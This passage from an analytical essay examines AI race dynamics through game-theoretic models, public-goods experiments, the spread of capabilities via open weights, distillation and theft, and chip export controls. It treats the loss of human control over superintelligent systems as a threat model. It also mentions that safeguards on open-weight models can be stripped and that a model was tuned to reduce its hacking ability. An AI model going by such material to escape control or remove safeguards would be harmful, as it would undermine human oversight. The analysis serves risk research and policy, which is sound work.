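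The state could also lose control of the system. Gradual progress would let other states catch up, so only a sudden jump in capability is likely to give a decisive advantage. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and nobody could easily stop a system able to defeat the strongest armies. Finally, even if the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower domestic institutions, so an American project meant to defend liberal democracy might end it.

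Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore give a state enough confidence to hold back.

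In the example of the 10% and 20% risks, an agreement has to make holding back safer for the United States than racing. Inspections would do this if they lowered the chance that China would build superintelligence from 20% to 5%. Even without inspections, holding back would be safer if racing added more than ten percentage points of war risk to the 10% risk of losing control.

The argument is weaker if leaders see the benefits of superintelligence but not the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make leaders underestimate the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues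 still oppose racing. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American race could provoke it to start. They recommend that the United States work on safety alone and with others.

### How bad a catastrophe must be for one side to stop alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race or to pause and make their systems safe. Winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The model expresses how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe defeat as a multiple of the gap between victory and defeat.

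For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give the following results:

- If the catastrophe is less than 1.6 units worse than defeat, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 units, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 units, each pauses whatever the other does.

The last threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. A clear leader with an 88% chance of winning would still have a 62% chance if it paused alone, so it would pause once the catastrophe was about 1.4 units worse than defeat. But its rival would keep racing until the catastrophe was 3.6 units worse. A large lead makes unilateral restraint more likely, but that restraint may also give the laggard a chance to catch up.

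In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike Tan's, the size of the catastrophe affects a state's choice, because a state that pauses and still wins averts the danger. People who agree about the risk of extinction may still disagree about racing because they differ over how bad defeat would be. A state that considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction races in this model. Katzke and Futerman's states also rank the two equally, but they can cooperate because mutual restraint in their model means that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model somebody eventually wins.

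### Whose losses count

A firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $48.5 trillion to the American population on the official figures, but only $10 billion to the firm with the $1 trillion stake. That firm would turn down a $20 billion programme that removed a point of risk, even though the benefit to the country would be more than 2,000 times the programme's cost. A firm with only a 5% chance of the same prize would pay at most $1 billion for the same reduction.

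Courts can't close this gap after the fact. Tan points out that extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect damages, and that no firm or state could post a deposit large enough to cover the loss. The privileged-group argument is therefore much stronger for large countries than for firms.

Executives would die in the catastrophe too, but their personal incentives may not favour caution. A founder who owns 1% of the firm with the $2 trillion prize would lose $1 billion in expectation from the slowdown that lowers the firm's chance of winning by five points. A one-point lower risk of death is worth $142,000 at the official value of life. But a billionaire would presumably pay far more than that to stay alive, and might get little from another billion dollars, so the founder might gain or lose overall from slowing down.

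Jones (2025) uses a standard economic model to show that the extinction risk people would accept in exchange for developing AI depends heavily on their attitude to risk. Someone for whom extra wealth loses its value only slowly would accept a one-time risk of up to 33%. More cautious people would accept no more than 2%, because they value a longer life more than further consumption. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even some of these cautious people would accept a 25% risk.

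In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people already alive, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A leader who agrees has good reason to fund safety research, which improves the odds of survival, but less reason to accept a long delay, during which people would keep dying of other causes.

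Heads of government also have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that the party in power in the United States has to think about elections every four years, which can favour policies that go against the country's long-term interest. This may help explain why, as Shulman and Thornley conclude, the United States spends far less on preventing catastrophes than would benefit its own citizens, even if no other country contributed. Free-riding cannot explain this gap, because a free-rider keeps spending until the cost exceeds its own benefit. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States could close the gap without an agreement with China or anyone else.

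## How the number of competing developers affects safety

Few firms have enough at stake to pay for much safety effort alone, so each firm's effort depends heavily on what its rivals do. Olson predicted that larger groups do worse at providing themselves with public goods, which for AI would mean that each new developer increases the danger. Most models of AI races support this prediction, but later work on public goods often does not. Which result holds depends on whether a new developer leaves less for the others.

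### A race for a fixed prize

The following model is only an illustration. Each of n identical firms chooses a speed x, and X is the sum of their speeds. One firm will win a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, x/X. Everyone survives with probability e^(−hX), where h measures how dangerous speed is. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each firm L. A firm's expected payoff is therefore

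e^(−hX) × (V × x/X + L) − L.

A little more speed raises the firm's chance of winning at the rate (X − x)/X², which is worth V × (X − x)/X². It also raises the danger at the rate h, and the firm then stands to lose its expected prize as well as L. Both effects matter only if everyone would otherwise have survived, so the survival probability cancels out. The firm stops speeding up when the gain equals the loss. Since the firms are identical, each has x = X/n, and the condition is

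V × (n − 1)/(nX) = h × (V/n + L),

which rearranges to

hX = (n − 1)/(1 + nL/V).

The chance of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−hX), then depends only on the number of firms and on how L compares with the prize.

| Firms | L = 0 | L = V | L = 10V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 28% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 86% | 39% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 98% | 49% | 7.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

With more rivals, a firm can take more of the chance of winning from others and has a smaller expected prize of its own to lose. Its loss from extinction, L, does not shrink, because extinction is as bad for one of five firms as for one of two. If L is ten times the prize, the danger with an unlimited number of firms is only about twice the danger with two.

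More competition can also slow each firm while raising the total speed. When L equals V, having five firms instead of two makes each firm 20% slower but doubles their combined speed. A single firm's slower pace could therefore be mistaken for evidence that competition had made the industry more careful.

The model's most important omission is any benefit to society from developing AI sooner. The prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, so the firms together would do best to go as slowly as possible, and a single firm would barely move. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some speed would be worth the danger, and a single firm might be too slow. The model also leaves out safety research, differences between firms, and firms' reactions to one another. It assumes that each new firm brings its own resources, which may not be true if developers are competing for the same chips and researchers.

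### Teams that know how close their rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) is the starting point for much of the later work on AI races. Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' level of enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

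If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% | 60% |
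| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra information both make a disaster more likely here. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety until the runner-up no longer gains by trying to overtake it. With enmity (e) at 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. Reducing e to 0.5 sharply lowers the disaster risks with three teams, to 0%, 25% and 32%.

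More teams can occasionally be safer. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model behind the information result, teams choose only once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to compete. The result therefore may not count against making developers more transparent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch and respond to each other over time, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

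### Splitting the same resources among more firms

A new developer may add to the industry's total resources or only divide them among more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models both cases. In the model, firms divide scarce resources, such as chips and staff, between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total, they shift some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

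When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical number, they race even if the expected value of racing is negative, as in Tan's suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains in an account of the research. Restricting computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

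### How much faster racing labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that advances more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability.

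When three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, that share would be 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months and carry a 6% chance of catastrophe. Labs can finish with so small a share because total computing power doubles every six months, reaching about 2,900 times its initial level by then.

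Gan compares the two paces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (a measure of total danger over the takeoff) for a lab to accept the delay.

- Under a common rule, the month must reduce the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving the payoff later.
- If each lab chooses its own pace but a lottery awards the prize, the figure is 0.75. One lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, but that lab still bears the full cost of finishing later.
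- If arriving early also improves a lab's chance of the prize, the figure is 8.3.

Free-riding, which Gan calls the hazard externality, accounts for the rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest. Removing the contest alone would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first would lower the chance to 33%, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

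The order matters because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning. Labs would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research without the contest and 3.1% without the hazard externality, so neither alone comes close to explaining the 50%.

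The number of labs also has a large effect.

| Labs | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that the number of labs does not change the industry's hazard at a given research share, so the increase comes entirely from incentives. If each lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, as in the illustration where L equals V. The total danger still rises in each case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

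### One careful lab, a common rule or open publication

If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is just over a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm, because a credible commitment to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. In the illustrative model with two firms and L = 0, if one firm halves its speed, the other slows by about a fifth, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to 47%. If both halved their speed, it would fall to 39%. But Gan finds that, for small changes in a three-lab race, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

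In Gan's model, more safety research is a poor substitute for a limit on speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because the labs would respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capabilities. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the chance to 4%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

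Open publication would work much better, at least in an ideal form. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry forward. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases come late, leave out some private research, and reach foreign competitors. Gan's model covers the danger of AI escaping human control, but not the danger of people misusing what the labs publish. The model also gives research no separate cost. If research had one, labs would have reason to leave capability research to one another, and this free-riding would slow the race further.

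### How far Gan's results depend on the inputs

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, then calculates how valuable a head start must be for labs to choose it. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals would need a 55% chance of the prize, compared with the 33% it would have if all three were level. The model therefore shows what incentives would explain an 18-month takeoff, not that competition produces one. If a head start mattered half as much, labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe.

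The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is smaller. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and free-riding becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, free-riding and impatience would push labs past the 50% research share even without a contest. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start can reproduce the 50% share.

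The case for delay depends most on progress in safety research. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. People who expect little progress from safety research may therefore reject pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance), even if they accept the rest of the model.

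A pace of 69 months isn't the best for society either, because the common rule maximises the labs' own payoff and ignores what their customers would gain from earlier AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The direction of Gan's result is more dependable than its size, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion about extra competitors with a different model. But in both models, as in the illustration, firms compete for a prize that one firm's success takes away from the others.

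### When larger groups provide more

Many public goods involve no such contest. The political scientist John Chamberlin argued in 1974 that Olson's prediction about group size can fail for non-rival goods, because a new member doesn't reduce anyone's benefit and may contribute.

Suppose each member of a group divides an income of 12 between private spending and a public good, and its well-being is its private spending multiplied by the total amount of the good. Each member then contributes until its remaining private spending equals the total amount of the good.

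| Members | Each contributes | Total supplied | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 66 |

Each member contributes less to safety as the group grows, but the total rises. Olson is still right that larger groups fall further short of the optimum, because the optimal total rises much faster than the actual one. Someone who cares about the absolute level of safety should welcome another member, even though free-riding gets worse.

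In 1988, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued for an exception that Olson had dismissed. If a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to include a few members with enough interest and resources to pay for it. For example, if each developer has an independent 10% chance of being willing to fund a safety project alone, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

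Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested the effect of group size with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. In games of this kind, each player divides tokens between a private account and a group account. If a token in the group account pays every member 0.3, the player who contributes it loses 0.7 overall whatever the size of the group, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. The group as a whole receives 1.2 from the token if it has four members and 30 if it has a hundred.

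*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that when each contributed token paid every member 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 achieved more of the possible gains than groups of 4 and 10. When each token paid every member 0.75, group size made no significant difference. In earlier experiments, reported in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew. The lower return, rather than the number of members, seems to have caused the problem in those groups.

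Increasing group size may also help cooperation up to a point and then hurt it. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model groups whose members repeatedly provide a public good but are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. In their model, adding a member encourages cooperation in relatively small groups, but in relatively large ones the temptation to free-ride dominates.

### Experiments on restraint

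Restraint among AI developers resembles a cartel in that each firm gains if it stops holding back while the others continue. Collusion usually hurts customers, though, whereas restraint in AI might protect them. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) tested collusion in experimental markets where two to five sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce. Some pairs colluded by limiting their output. Markets with three sellers tended to produce the amount expected from firms acting separately, and those with four or five never colluded.

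Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play companies in a technology race. In each round, a player advanced one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe, which also gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

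The main analysis of 338 participants supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found a strong link between players' choices and their rival's previous move. For players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

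The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both sides had just played Safe, being further ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. The pattern also changed after a player's own Unsafe move. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests competitive pressure but not free-riding.

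If developers copy one another's risky moves, adding rivals gives each developer more chances to copy one. For example, if each rival has an independent 30% chance of starting with a risky move, a firm with one rival has a 30% chance of seeing such a move, while a firm with four rivals has a 76% chance of seeing at least one. Experiments with pairs can't show whether people would respond as strongly to one careless rival out of four as they do to a single careless rival.

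In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to language models and extended it to races with up to five players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%.

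These results are weak evidence about the effect of competition, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed along with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Pham and colleagues also found that a model could answer questions about the rules without being able to follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 97% of the rules questions correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

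### Which kinds of safety effort suffer from more developers

The replies to Olson fit published alignment research better than the race models do, because any number of developers can use the same discovery and each new developer might make another. But competition may still reduce what each firm spends on this research, since a firm with a smaller chance of winning the race has less to lose in a catastrophe. The non-rival argument is therefore strongest for research funded by governments and charities, whose stake in safety doesn't shrink when another company enters the market. Incident reports are similar, because more developers can both supply reports and learn from them, though each developer that shares a report still risks giving its competitors an advantage.

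The race models and the cartel experiments apply to firms deciding whether to slow AI development. A firm that slows down loses sales to its rivals and is less likely to win the race, and an agreement to slow down becomes harder to keep as more firms join. Firms have a similar incentive to avoid an alignment technique that makes a model slower or more expensive to run. Additional developers could therefore help discover such a technique while making it less likely that everyone uses it.

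Additional developers can increase the risk that someone fails to protect their model weights, even if they don't change anyone's incentives. If each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping its weights safe, the chance that all of them succeed is 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. A merger between two developers could therefore improve security and make restraint easier, but it would also remove one independent source of safety research.

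## How the spread of AI capabilities adds actors

The number of frontier AI developers can fall even as more actors become able to build or run models above a given level of danger, such as models that can break into a company's network without human help. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, which keeps most firms out of the race for the lead, but last year's capabilities keep getting cheaper to reproduce.

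The two groups cause different problems. Frontier developers compete for the prize in the race models. Protection against misuse depends on the larger group, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist.

### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because each dollar buys more computing power and because better algorithms need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, while the amount needed to classify images with a given accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years. This roughly matches one of the paper's examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.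 Language models seem to have followed a similar path. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $4 billion to train today, and the cost falls by three quarters each year. A large firm can spend $1 billion on training, a medium one $100 million and a small one $20 million.

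| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can train it | What $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
| 1 | $1 billion | Large firm | $4 billion |
| 2 | $250 million | Large firm | $16 billion |
| 3 | $62.5 million | Large and medium firms | $64 billion |
| 4 | $15.6 million | All three | $256 billion |

Pilz and colleagues call the growing number of firms in the third column the access effect, and the growing power of a fixed budget in the last column the performance effect. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. The large firm discovers the capability two years before anyone else. By the time the medium firm has it, the large firm can train a far more powerful model and still has ten times the medium firm's computing power.

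In this example, efficiency gains preserve the lead without extending it. Pilz and colleagues think the lead grows in practice because the largest investors also raise their spending fastest and keep their best algorithms secret. If the large firm doubled its spending every two years while the medium firm's stayed the same, its tenfold advantage would grow to fortyfold after four years.

The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves performance much. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

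### Copying instead of training

A developer that publishes a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training it. When customers can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests or close accounts, but it loses that control over an open-weight model. According to Forkast, anyone who has the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, can quickly remove the safeguards and run the model out of the developer's sight. Running a model that large still takes expensive hardware, but *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

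A developer can also use distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers, without paying for the research that made those answers possible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US presidential science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The stronger model's developer can restrict suspicious accounts, but it can't withhold the model's answers from everyone if it wants to sell them.

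Theft can give an actor a frontier model without delay. Pilz and colleagues believe that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups are capable of attempting it. Theft increases the number of actors with dangerous capabilities but not necessarily the number of frontier developers, because the thief still has to learn how to build the next model.

Employees who change jobs carry that kind of knowledge with them. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in detail, but in 2023 it published almost no such details about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that as developers became more secretive, efficiency improvements came to spread mainly through staff who switched companies. Departing staff can also start new frontier developers, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

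All of these actors need chips, but they can rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and a newcomer with enough money could do the same. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese firms to reach the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

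### The two counts in late 2026

Very few companies were at the frontier in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026).

Dangerous models are hard to count because nobody has agreed on the level of capability that makes a model dangerous. Regulators have instead used the amount of computation in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The European Union's AI law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that level, from 12 developers, and 22 more that might be. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the United States chose for a framework on AI exports, though several of the newest models from OpenAI and Google had no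 estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

Regulators can limit how many models a computation threshold covers by raising it as the frontier advances, but older models do not become safer when better ones appear. A rising threshold tracks the number of actors near the frontier. A fixed threshold comes closer to tracking how many have reached a given capability, though it misses those that do so with less computation.

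Once a dangerous model's weights are public, the actors who can use it include anyone with suitable hardware. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

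Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen. All these estimates leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

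A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In a simulated attack on a computer network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that government testers had rated best at hacking in June, completed 11.

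### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

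Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full material. It gave each model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on the full material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on only 33.3%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

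The benefit to the public was smaller still, because attackers can use whichever open model is best. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks by Moonshot's count. Moonshot lowered its own model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the best score available to attackers fell by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. The public would have gotten the rest of the benefit only if DeepSeek had weakened its model too.

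Moonshot's restraint may not have hurt it much commercially. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But some defenders lost a useful tool, because people who look for flaws to fix them need many of the same skills as attackers.

Moonshot also stated a principle that open releases should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this rule, an open model would never be the first to reach a new level of hacking ability. But the rule sets no minimum delay, and it puts no upper limit on open models' hacking ability as the frontier advances.

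### What more actors do to an agreement

Each new developer is another party to monitor. If developers monitor one another directly, three developers form three pairs and twelve form 66. A joint inspectorate would deal with each developer only once, but it would be a public good that somebody had to fund. An agreement can bind developers before they publish a model, but it can't easily reach the people who then download it, who may not appear on anyone's list. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have recalled the copies that people already had.

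New actors also shorten the time that leaders can hold back without losing their lead. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and their followers keep advancing at the leaders' previous pace. If the leaders stop, they lose their lead in four months, and if they halve their pace, they lose it in eight. Customers can then switch to a model that is just as good and may be cheaper. The common rule in Gan's model delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months, so leaders with a four-month lead could not follow it alone and stay ahead.

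The weakest link also tends to get weaker, since each new developer might be the least careful yet. A careless developer does little harm while its models are weak, but that protection disappears as capabilities spread. Immediate publication ends the race in Gan's model, but it would also give the least careful actors the latest capabilities.

### How far chips and head starts help

Computing power remains concentrated, so governments have some hope of limiting the number of actors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, how much computing power five American frontier developers used at the end of 2025.

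| Developer | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, which made it much harder for a newcomer to match. Purchases on this scale are hard to hide, so chip controls probably limit the number of frontier developers, even if some chips get through.

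Export controls on chips are less effective at limiting the number of actors whose AI exceeds a fixed level of danger. Suppose the controls leave a country's developers with a tenth of the computing power currently needed to train a model with a given capability. They can train one once algorithms become ten times as efficient, which would take about 30 months at the rate Pilz and colleagues report for image classification. They may get there sooner if they can distil a leading model. If somebody publishes the model's weights, they need only enough chips to run it. The controls still limit how many copies of a model an actor can run at once, and so how much it can do with the model.

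If followers advance mainly by copying, leaders can slow down with less fear of being overtaken. The distillation allegations suggest that followers do, as does the description of open models as in "perpetual catch-up" by Interconnects, an AI newsletter. But followers also make their own discoveries. Moonshot reported that changes to Kimi K3's design, training methods and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

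Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close their current 4.4-month gap in a little under a year. Catching up would be consistent with either explanation, because a follower that copies can also catch up quickly and then get stuck. Testing whether followers could pass the leaders would require the leaders to slow down, and a leader that slowed down in the mistaken belief that it could not be passed would lose its lead.

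Even a temporary lead is useful if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues recommend that large developers look for dangerous capabilities early, tell governments what they find, and use their stronger models to build protection before weaker actors catch up. For instance, a company could use a leading model to find and fix flaws in its software during the six or seven months before an open model becomes equally good at exploiting them.

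The repairs must also reach users quickly. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start over attackers can disappear if a company publishes a repair weeks before it ships the update.

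AI may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. For capabilities that favour attackers this strongly, they recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict their spread before it begins.

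## Whether large actors carry small ones

Most actors that enter the field as AI spreads are much smaller than the leaders, and Olson expected the small members of a group to rely on the large ones to provide what benefits them all. If he was right, the United States, China and the richest developers should do most of the safety work while everyone else free-rides. That seems roughly true of firms, but the available evidence on public funding for testing AI models suggests the opposite for governments.

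### Why the largest actor may pay for everything

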